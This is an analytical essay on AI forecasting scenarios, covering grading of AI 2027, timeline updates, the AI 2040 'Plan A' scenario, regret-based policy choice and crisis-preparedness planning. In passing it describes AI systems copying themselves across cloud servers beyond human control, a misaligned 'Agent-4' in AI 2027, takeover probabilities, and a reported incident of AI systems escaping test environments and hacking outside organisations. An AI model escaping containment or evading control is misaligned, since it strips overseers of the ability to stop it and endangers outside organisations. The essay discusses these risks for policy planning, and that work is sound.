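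The prediction about propaganda is even harder to check. Kokotajlo thinks he was probably wrong about its scale, but says it could be as large as he predicted without anyone knowing, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. His prediction that the internet would divide into separate systems for liberals and conservatives is much easier to check, and it was wrong. Kokotajlo now thinks he extended a political trend too far. In 2021 many technology companies seemed openly left-wing in how they moderated speech, and he expected them to use AI for the same purpose and provoke a backlash. Instead, several changed sides or became more neutral.

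The evaluator had the impression that the technical claims were more accurate than the claims about society. If so, an author could reasonably be more confident about what AI will be able to do than about how people will use it. Kokotajlo overestimated AI's influence in some ways, but he appears to have underestimated how many people would use chatbots. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to them regularly in 2026, and he says the number is already in the billions.

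Kokotajlo's mistaken predictions about games were specific enough for him to learn from. He expected developers to produce agents by combining language models with game-playing systems, and thought they would probably train them on Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Developers did combine the two lines of research, but they trained their agents on mathematics, coding and web research. Kokotajlo also imagined assistants playing video games with their users. He had not considered that processing the images would be expensive and bring in little revenue. He says he should have done more rough calculations about the business, a check that other scenario writers can also use. If he had predicted only that useful agents would arrive by 2025, he would have been right, but he would have had no specific mistakes to learn from.

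### AI 2027 at about two-thirds speed

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 part of AI 2027 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They concluded that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace and that most of the other predictions were on time.

| Measure | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
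| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion as of October 2025 |
| Lead over the next American company | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The SWE-bench score rose from 72 to 74.5 per cent, a gain of 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Computing power was mostly on pace, although the authors think no company had trained a model substantially larger than GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. They are very uncertain about this because companies reveal little about training.

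The 65 per cent depends on how the team combined its results. It averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which gave between 58 and 66 per cent. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The team rejected this because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, while its main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power. This is a fair reason, and the choice made the team's predictions look less accurate.

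The result for METR's time horizons depends on the version of the forecast. The team compared the length of task that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time with the curve it had originally published, and found that progress was at 66 per cent of the forecast pace. Against a corrected curve from the same model, progress was at 104 per cent. The corrected curve is the better test of the model, but the original is the better test of what readers were told to expect, because they couldn't have planned around a curve that appeared later.

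AI 2027's forecast of AI's contribution to AI research scored lowest, at 17 per cent. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, an AI 2027 author attributed this mainly to a revised estimate of the starting point. When AI 2027 came out, METR had not yet released a trial in which developers worked more slowly with AI tools, so the team's estimate for early 2025 was too high. AI Futures Project later judged that AI was helping about as much at the end of 2025 as the team had originally assumed for the beginning. That error makes the pace measured from the starting point hard to interpret.

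The descriptions of AI agents were more accurate. As in the story, the first general assistants struggled to attract users, while coding agents changed programmers' work but remained unreliable. People used coding agents through workplace chat services less than the team expected. The leading company had a much smaller lead than OpenBrain, and the size of that lead matters more to the plot than any benchmark score. In response, the team wrote its 2026 scenario with three close competitors.

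The team included some easy claims, such as that companies train models to follow a written specification, which the team says was already true when it published. Claims like these make a list of successes look longer than it should.

A survey of forecasters provides a partial baseline. Respondents expected the SWE-bench score to reach 88 per cent by the end of 2025, but it reached 81, so they were too optimistic, as the AI 2027 team was. They did worse than the team on revenue, predicting only about half of what the leading AI companies earned combined, while the team came close for one company. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains why good benchmark forecasts would not settle the argument about timelines. Two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about when AI will match human abilities, because one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide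 to real progress.

### The August regrading

The team raised its estimate to about 75 per cent in a note added in July 2026. In August, AI Futures Project put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 per cent, depending on which measures it used and how it averaged them.

Some of the increase may come from a change in method. The team dropped its old predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been surprisingly slow. A calculation meant to show how accurate the scenario has been should include those early misses, although focusing on recent evidence is reasonable when forecasting what comes next.

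The authors thought their chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. They thought the next chapter, "China Wakes Up", was less so, since they had seen no sign that China's government had merged the country's AI projects. Several of its details held up, though. Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, compared with six in the story, and China's 12 per cent share of computing power still seemed a reasonable estimate. A government relying on the chapter would have been wrong to plan for a Chinese national project, but about right to expect a six-month gap.

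The largest numerical error was about how much attention the public pays to AI. The survey the team had chosen showed no increase. The team wonders whether it was a poor measure, because AI seems much more prominent to them than it did a year earlier. They may be right, but a forecaster who replaces a measure after a forecast fails can explain away almost any error. Writing down two or three measures in advance would make this harder.

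### How the authors changed their forecasts

The authors use the story to forecast as well as to check their record. They write a detailed trajectory, wait, see whether events are roughly following it, and then stretch or shorten the rest to match the pace so far. In AI 2027, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, that becomes

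21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months,

or late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors then moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. Either calculation assumes that later events will follow the story as well as the early ones did. This is doubtful, because the early chapters mostly extend existing trends and the later ones describe AI that speeds up its own development.

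The AI 2027 authors' timelines lengthened during 2025. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August the team's timelines shortened slightly again.

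The August update also included a simple way to predict when this will happen. Let *u* be the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, so that *u* = 2 means they work twice as fast. The authors assume that *u* − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder, which gives

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

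or about May 2028. But nobody knows the present speed-up very well. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, and METR thought these figures were too low. Anthropic's own staff gave an average of 4. A starting value of 1.2 would move the date to about May 2029, and a value of 4 would move it to about September 2027.

On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger change. It starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and from a guess that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If both are right, AI is speeding up research five months earlier than in AI 2027. All the paper's authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50 per cent chance of one before 2029.

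The new forecast relies heavily on one uncertain estimate about one company. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. The authors say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that many other people reconsidered their timelines after the same METR report. Their agreement adds less support than it seems to, because they were responding to the same evidence.

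Forecasters should change their minds when they see new evidence, but this makes their record harder to judge. In August, Lifland wrote that his original median of 2030 for a superhuman coder looked more accurate than the earlier model's date of December 2028. Less than three months later, he expected a superhuman researcher, a more difficult milestone, in 2027. A forecaster who moves from 2027 to 2029 and back can claim to have been right whether the event happens in 2027 or 2029, so a grader should decide in advance which dated forecast to mark. AI 2027 is useful for grading because its text stays the same.

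In August the authors also clarified that their forecast assumes AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies pause development, the late arrival of the predicted AI would not clearly show that the forecast was wrong.

### The 2023 British scenarios and the world of 2026

The UK's Government Office for Science has not graded its 2023 scenarios, but its 2026 edition describes what changed in between. The office reviewed the five original uncertainties and decided they still covered the main questions about AI's future. It made a few changes after comments from reviewers.

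| 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capability | Capability, now including constraints such as computing power |
| Ownership, access and constraints | Distribution and model access |
| Safety | Security |
| Level and distribution of use | Adoption, with labour displacement as a separate uncertainty |
| Geopolitics | Global cooperation |

The office kept its list of uncertainties through three years of rapid change, but had to rewrite every narrative and all the supporting evidence. This suggests that planners can rely on a good list of questions for longer than on the answers. The test is weak, though, because questions as broad as how capable AI will be and how many people will use it would stay relevant almost whatever happened.

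Of the 2023 scenarios, AI Disappoints differs most clearly from the world of 2026. In it, AI improves more slowly than many expected and investors lose interest. Spending by the largest technology firms instead more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the length of software tasks that AI can complete in about half of attempts rose from around 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. But the scenario describes 2030, so its supporters could say that the disappointment is still to come.

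The other scenarios each match part of what happened. A few American companies still lead, as in Advanced AI on a Knife Edge. Authoritarian states have capable systems, as in the AI "Wild West", and China now leads in open-weight models. These models reach the level of the best private ones after about three months, so access lies between the extremes of 1 and 5 that the Government Office for Science gave its scenarios in 2023. The office had allowed for a mixture of scenarios in its report that year.

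An event could still have fallen outside the set. The 2023 scores for global cooperation are never higher than 3, and those for use are never lower than 2. Suppose the future can mix the scenarios freely, with each score anywhere between the lowest and highest in the set. The five scales then allow

5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 1,500

combinations out of 3,125, or 48 per cent. A world with strong international agreements on AI would be among the other 52 per cent. But the office never said that such a world was unlikely, so even a global treaty would have revealed a gap in the set and not a false prediction.

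The scales also change with events. In the 2026 edition, even AI with the lowest capability score writes nearly all code. The office can therefore keep a "slow" scenario in every edition, however fast AI improves. This keeps each new set useful to officials, but it means nobody can use the scores to check whether earlier expectations were too low. Fixed limits allow that check. For example, METR's figure of 12 hours is clearly above the four hours in the OECD's stalling class.

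The 2023 report made one checkable prediction, that a few large technology companies would dominate the most advanced AI over the next few years. The 2026 edition reports that a small number of American companies still do, although it lists three Chinese developers alongside them. The prediction was fairly safe, since the same companies were already ahead in 2023.

### Shorter scenarios and quicker feedback

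Alvin Ånestrand, who writes about forecasting AI, proposed a faster test in early 2025. He planned to write one or two specific scenarios for the coming months and years, wait a few months, check what came true, and use the results to improve his method. A writer who does this every six months could learn from ten attempts in five years, while the AI 2027 team would still be checking one scenario.

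Ånestrand also wanted scenarios to separate well-supported predictions from those that are mostly guesses. For instance, he gave a 70 per cent chance that AI systems would be copying themselves across cloud servers without human control before 2030. He did not put numbers on the damage they would do, because he felt he knew too little about how easily they could get resources or how hard they would be to shut down. A grader could score the 70 per cent forecast and treat any description of the damage as an illustration.

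Over six months, an author can do well by extending current trends, so success over that period is weak evidence that the same author can predict a change that breaks those trends. Kokotajlo similarly thinks AI 2027 may be harder to get right than his earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. The earlier scenario covered the steps from models that predict text to chatbots, and then to agents and models that reason in writing. AI 2027 goes through several more technological changes in less time. When Collier asked how much his earlier success should increase her trust in AI 2027, he answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either".

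### Why the record cannot rank the methods

Many of the 35 claims in *What 2026 Looks Like* depend on how fast AI improved, so they are not separate tests. One good judgment about scaling could have made a dozen of them correct. Both detailed scenarios also have the same lead author, Kokotajlo, so it is hard to know whether the method worked or he is simply a good forecaster.

People also remember the stories that turned out well. Suppose 20 people each wrote a detailed scenario in 2021, and each had a 10 per cent chance of matching events as closely as Kokotajlo did. The chance that at least one would succeed is

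1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

If one of 20 detailed scenarios turned out to be accurate, readers would probably hear about that one and forget the other 19. This doesn't show that Kokotajlo was lucky, and he explained his reasoning at the time. But to estimate how often detailed scenarios succeed, someone would have to find and grade the forgotten ones too.

The British scenarios can't be used for comparison, because they describe a later date and the office gave them no probabilities. A proper test would need several teams with similar experience. An organiser could randomly assign half the teams to write one detailed pathway each, and the rest to write a small set of broad scenarios each. All the teams would then give probabilities for the same 50 events over the next two years, and people who didn't know which method each team had used would score the results.

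## Which level of detail serves which decision

Planners can choose a level of detail to suit the decision they face, even though we can't tell from the record which kind of scenario is more accurate. Someone with a single plan needs to find out where it would fail, which usually takes a story. Much shorter scenarios are often enough when planners are choosing among several plans and have to compare them in different futures.

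### Testing one plan

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) proposes that anyone with a policy on advanced AI test it by trying to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether each government and company is already doing whatever best serves its interests, and must give a reason if one isn't. The project calls this "scenario scrutiny" and thinks many proposals would fail it.

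| Proposal | Problem that appears when the author writes the story |
|---|---|
| Develop AGI democratically, among many nations | The author may have no arrangement in mind beyond the attractive words |
| Retrain displaced workers, as in earlier technological changes | AGI may also be able to do the jobs they retrain for |
| Beat China to AGI | The winner has perhaps a year's lead and no plan for using it |
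| Sign an international agreement on AI safety | Countries that were racing still have reasons to break it |
| Make AI developers liable for harm | In AI 2027, liability doesn't help OpenBrain decide whether to shut down Agent-4 with a rival two months behind |

For its next scenario, the project's team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. They then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify compliance, and that much of this technology didn't exist. They added an emergency programme to develop it, named after Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. This also changed which policies the team considered most urgent. Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), estimates that the technology would take one to two years to get ready, so governments that hoped to sign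 a deal in 2029 would need to start work by 2027 or 2028. Someone who wrote only "the two countries should agree to a pause" could easily miss the need to start early.

Passing the test doesn't make a policy good. The team compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. The client should require one, but submitting it doesn't earn the builder the contract. The result also depends on the chosen scenario, which the team accepts. Liability looks irrelevant in a story about a race and a misaligned AI, but it might work well in one where criminals misuse AI and the courts can still make developers pay. For smaller policies, the team suggests asking how far the author had to depart from the most likely story before the policy made a difference. This question is useful because almost any policy can succeed in some scenario.

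The AI Futures Project acknowledges four drawbacks of writing a scenario as a story. Readers may get stuck on particulars because they can't tell which details the writer is confident about and which the plot needs. Writers don't want to interrupt a story with lines like "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". A story also takes longer to read than a list of principles, which is a problem for busy officials. Writers may become more confident while remaining confused about the parts they skipped. They may also fix on one future and neglect policies that would work in others, which the team thinks is perhaps the biggest risk. Notes and outside reviewers can help with the first and third problems, but the fourth requires more scenarios.

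### A plan written out to 2040

The team applied the test to its own recommendations in AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario released on 9 July 2026. The AI Futures Project's short announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but in the story the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Alexander explains that the team stipulated that the United States makes good decisions, while everyone else behaves naturally and cheats when it benefits them.

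The PDF edition runs to 90 pages. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarises its chapters, which cover most years separately.

| Year | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress passes an AI transparency law that changes little |
| 2028 | AI becomes the biggest issue in the presidential election |
| 2029 | The United States proposes a deal and China accepts. Both declare their AI chips and pause new training |
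| 2030 | AI research restarts in the open, under joint rules |
| 2032 | Real GDP grows by about 50 per cent in one year |
| 2035 | AI matches the top human experts in every field, and developers stop making it more capable |
| 2040 | Regulators let cautious progress towards superintelligence resume |

The account of how the two governments check on each other is especially detailed. Companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s, a common AI chip, which cost about $100 million, are the first to declare their holdings. By the end of 2029, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of AI computing power. New research then moves to data centres where international inspectors ensure that everything is logged and published, while people's ordinary use of AI stays private.

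The scenario's writers used these checks to estimate roughly how long the slowdown could last. According to Alexander, who puts the hidden share at 1.5 per cent, they calculate that a secret project with that much computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Agreements of this kind also tend to break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran did. In the scenario, the two countries therefore develop AI as fast as they safely can, up to the level of the best human experts, and use it to solve the remaining safety problems before the deal fails.

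A long delay also becomes riskier if companies keep making chips, because AI research would go much faster if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo explained this to Lawfare, which publishes a podcast on law and security, in August 2026. He guesses that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times as fast, so a hundred times as much would make it nearly ten times as fast. If the step from automated research to superintelligence would have taken a year when the deal began, it would take five or six weeks if the deal collapsed after computing power had grown a hundredfold. Under the proposal, each country would build its new data centres where the other could easily destroy them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. Any plan for a long slowdown that lets chip production continue needs some answer to this problem, though critics may find this one far-fetched.

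Writing out the plan did not expose all its weaknesses before publication. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he possibly regrets that nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first, because it may be easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely. Hamamoto reports that the team published tentative proposals for domestic rules that same month.

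### Objections to Plan A

The authors think their own plan is unlikely to happen. Hamamoto reports that they give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance, depending on the author, and give a race at nearly full speed 25 to 50 per cent. Lifland estimates that if the United States attempted Plan A from early 2029, there would be a 72 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, compared with 25 per cent in a race. He has little confidence in the exact figures. If they were right, shifting five percentage points of probability from the race to Plan A would reduce the chance of a takeover by

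0.05 × (0.72 − 0.25) ≈ 0.024,

or a little over two percentage points. An improbable plan can therefore be worth promoting. But the calculation relies on an author's marks for his own plan, and someone who expects no superintelligence before 2050 would see mostly costs.

This disagreement about how capable AI will become underlies many of the objections in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued that its controls on computing would lead to authoritarian government, and said that to change his mind he would need evidence of a fast takeoff and a real risk of losing control. Nate Soares, who expects superintelligence to be extremely dangerous, doubts that the plan would work as written, but thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades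 leaders to stop development altogether.

Other critics accept the danger but doubt that the deal is politically feasible. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the terms most attractive to China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. *AI 2040* points out that an enforced tie suits China because it is behind. By the same reasoning, the United States has a reason to refuse. The story avoids this difficulty by assuming that the American government chooses well, although American agreement may be harder to secure than China's.

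A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the AI Futures Project announcement also raised a technical objection, arguing that controlling data centres won't be enough if researchers can still publish their ideas, because someone may discover how to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Another reader replied that the plan does try to slow progress in algorithms. Kokotajlo added that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. But the plan also requires almost all AI research to be public, and nobody can recall an algorithm once it has spread. The plan accepts this risk in exchange for outside scrutiny.

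Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of Plan A, thinks that mixing hopes with predictions makes it hard to tell which parts a government should aim for. Mowshowitz reports that many readers had this trouble. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, points to a supplement that separates the hopes from the predictions. The supplement is useful, but someone who reads only the story still faces the first of the drawbacks the team listed.

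The audience for such a text is also unclear. A commenter on the forum thread *AI 2040*, started by Tremlett (2026), had always struggled to understand who these scenarios were for and doubted that politicians cared about some of the ideas in them. The scenario's writers wanted to reach policymakers in Washington. According to Alexander, they moved the question of how to share out the galaxies to an epilogue and a supplement to avoid putting those readers off. They also published a one-page summary in September, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee at the end of that month. Officials will probably read the summary, while their staff and critics can check the longer version for problems.

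### Choosing among several policies

A government usually has several policies to choose from, and Plan A can't show which would do best if, for example, AI progress stalled. Robust decision making suits this kind of choice because it favours a policy that does reasonably well in many futures over one that is best only in the most likely one.

Regret is one way to compare policies. A policy's regret in a scenario is how far its score falls below that of the best available policy. Suppose a government preparing for dangerous AI can wait, set up a small response unit that it can expand later, or require licences for all advanced AI. In each scenario, each policy gets an invented score from 0 to 100 that takes account of both costs and benefits.

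| Policy | Progress stalls | Steady progress, safe AI | Steady progress, dangerous AI | Rapid progress, dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 90 | 95 | 30 | 5 |
| Small unit | 80 | 85 | 70 | 50 |
| Licences | 40 | 35 | 75 | 70 |

Subtracting each score from the highest score in its column gives the regrets.

| Policy | Progress stalls | Steady, safe | Steady, dangerous | Rapid, dangerous | Largest regret |
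|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 45 | 65 | 65 |
| Small unit | 10 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Licences | 50 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The small unit has by far the lowest maximum regret, although it isn't the best policy in any of the four scenarios. A government that prepared only for the most likely scenario would never choose it.

The government can also choose the unit without agreeing on exact probabilities. Let *p* be the combined chance of the two dangerous scenarios, and suppose that those two are equally likely and so are the other two. Waiting then does better than the unit on average only if

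10(1 − *p*) > 42.5*p*,

which means that *p* is below about 19 per cent. Licences do better only if

12.5*p* > 45(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* is above about 78 per cent. An official who puts the danger at 30 per cent and one who puts it at 70 per cent can therefore support the same policy.

Only the rapid scenario, where the unit does worst, needs a month-by-month account, which could help explain the low score. It might show, for example, that the unit would spend half a year waiting for legal powers to inspect data centres. If granting those powers in advance raised the unit's score in that scenario from 50 to 65 and lowered it by 2 points in each of the others, its largest regret would fall from 20 to 12.

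The answer depends on which scenarios are in the table. If it included only the two dangerous ones, licences would have no regret. The first British set had the same bias because it had no benign future. The method also gives a far-fetched scenario as much influence as a likely one, so planners still have to judge which scenarios to include.

Some measures are useful in many futures and under several plans. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, on the blog Noahpinion, includes proposals to speed up verification technology and to improve the government's ability to understand automated AI research. Plan A also depends on verification, so a government could fund verification work before deciding whether it wants a deal with China.

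### Preparing for a crisis

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply robust decision making to emergencies. They argue that governments can more easily work out what they would need to do in a range of crises than predict which crisis will come. For example, an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government prepared too narrowly for one version of a pandemic and did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19.

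The team's scenarios cover four dangers: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each, the team chose three features, each with two possible values, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They chose scenarios for variety, not likelihood. In an earlier American exercise that lacked this variety, 12 of the 15 planning scenarios involved terrorism, so the list of capabilities that officials drew from them also leaned towards terrorism.

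These scenarios can be short. A planner told only that an unreleased AI model has copied itself to rented computers can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal power it would need to shut the computers down. The answers depend little on how the developer built the model.

Mengesha and colleagues list 65 capabilities a government might need, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing AI systems already in use. For every scenario, raters judge whether a capability would apply, whether the government could use it without special preparation and whether anything could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. Governments can apply different rules to the same ratings. A cautious government might want capabilities that help in many scenarios without serious side effects, while another might count only those that would change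 the outcome of the crisis.

In a pilot study, the team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules. But when the team counted only decisive capabilities, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems qualified in 32 per cent. Coordination seems to help in most crises without being enough to end them.

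The team judged that governments would need to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once. If a government had an independent 90 per cent chance of having each one ready, it would have all 12 ready only about 28 per cent of the time (0.9¹²). It would do better to check the whole set than to perfect one or two capabilities.

The team stresses that these results are tentative. Only members of the research team rated the capabilities, with at most two raters for each. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team kept the most severe one, so the collection probably exaggerates the need for drastic measures. A full study would need several raters for each of 1,820 pairs (65 capabilities times 28 scenarios). Governments can act on the team's least demanding recommendations without waiting for that study. They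 can decide now which institution would lead in each type of crisis, and check that it has working contacts with AI developers and foreign regulators.

### Planning across departments

Different departments need different details, but they should start from the same broad future. If each wrote its own scenario, the finance ministry might assume stable employment while the welfare department prepared for a recession. The Government Office for Science's scenarios can provide a shared starting point. In one of them, Transformation Economy, the finance ministry could work out how quickly income tax receipts would fall, and the education department could use the same level of unemployment to describe what happens to students halfway through a degree in accounting.

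The British scenarios describe whole societies, which makes them a poor guide to who should do what in an emergency. Mengesha and colleagues therefore see their crisis scenarios as a supplement to the British ones. In a first check, each crisis could happen in at least two of the five British futures, although most fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn. A department could combine the two sets by choosing one of the British futures and asking what would happen if a particular crisis struck in it.

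Departments also need to know when to change their plans. In a 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, instead of planning around a single date. They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, because an official who hears only that an event has a 20 per cent chance doesn't learn whether a particular policy would change that chance. According to the report, language models drafted most of the text, while human researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised it. The advice doesn't depend on who wrote it, but readers may want to check the cited evidence with extra care.

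Sarma and colleagues suggest that security measures should respond to new AI capabilities, while changes to workforce policy can wait until AI affects jobs. They propose that once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or substantially automates more than half of AI research, officials should reconsider any plan that assumes slow progress.

The first trigger may not be far off. A two-week project takes about 80 hours of work, and METR estimated that in February 2026 AI could complete tasks of about 12 hours roughly half the time. That length would reach 80 hours around September 2027 if it doubled every seven months, or around January 2027 if it doubled every four. A department that reviewed its plans once a year could be months late. Officials should also decide in advance what success rate the trigger requires, since a department might reasonably wait until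 AI completes such projects 80 or 95 per cent of the time.

Triggers could also help people who disagree about AI to agree on a policy. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests that supporters and opponents of a slowdown choose warning signs together, such as unemployment above 25 per cent. If enough of them occurred within a fixed period, both sides would become more open to slowing AI down. Each side could accept this because it expects events to prove it right. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make the agreement and why anyone would keep it, since developers have passed many supposed red lines with little hesitation. A trigger written into law, with a named official who must act on it, would be harder to ignore.

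### Effects on the public

A published scenario also reaches people who have no plan to test. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AI 2027 went "mega viral" and that he thinks it improved public discussion of AI. Most of a scenario's audience will see only a short version, though. Mowshowitz expected people to reduce Plan A to about five points, beginning with slowing AI down and making a deal with China. An Axios reporter summarised its advice as "slow everything down", which leaves out that AI reaches the level of top human experts by 2035. Ngo suggested removing the dates so that people would pay attention to the content. Mowshowitz replied that critics would then complain about the missing dates, and he is probably right. An author who wants to influence the public should also write the short version.

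A vivid scenario might also encourage the events it describes. An American official who reads in AI 2027 that DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain could decide that the United States must go faster, even though the scenario was meant as a warning. Ngo raised a related objection to Plan A's emphasis on a race with China, because he expects other kinds of disruption. Larsen answers that people in Washington already talk about AI as a race. If so, one more story may not change much, but it could still make the race seem inevitable. Showing a believable way out of the race, as Plan A tries to do, reduces that risk.

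Such effects are hard to measure. Soon after Plan A came out, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development. Kokotajlo found this encouraging, but the petition doesn't show that the scenario persuaded anyone. News had also broken that month of AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic escaping their test environments and hacking into outside organisations.

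Detail can also help attackers. A list of what a government can't yet do in an AI crisis might interest them, for example. Mengesha and colleagues decided that the benefits of publishing their list outweighed the risk, because it draws on published scenarios, describes the work of governments rather than methods of attack, and reveals gaps that an adversary could probably find anyway. Someone writing about the theft of an AI model could similarly describe what the defenders must do without explaining how the thieves got in.
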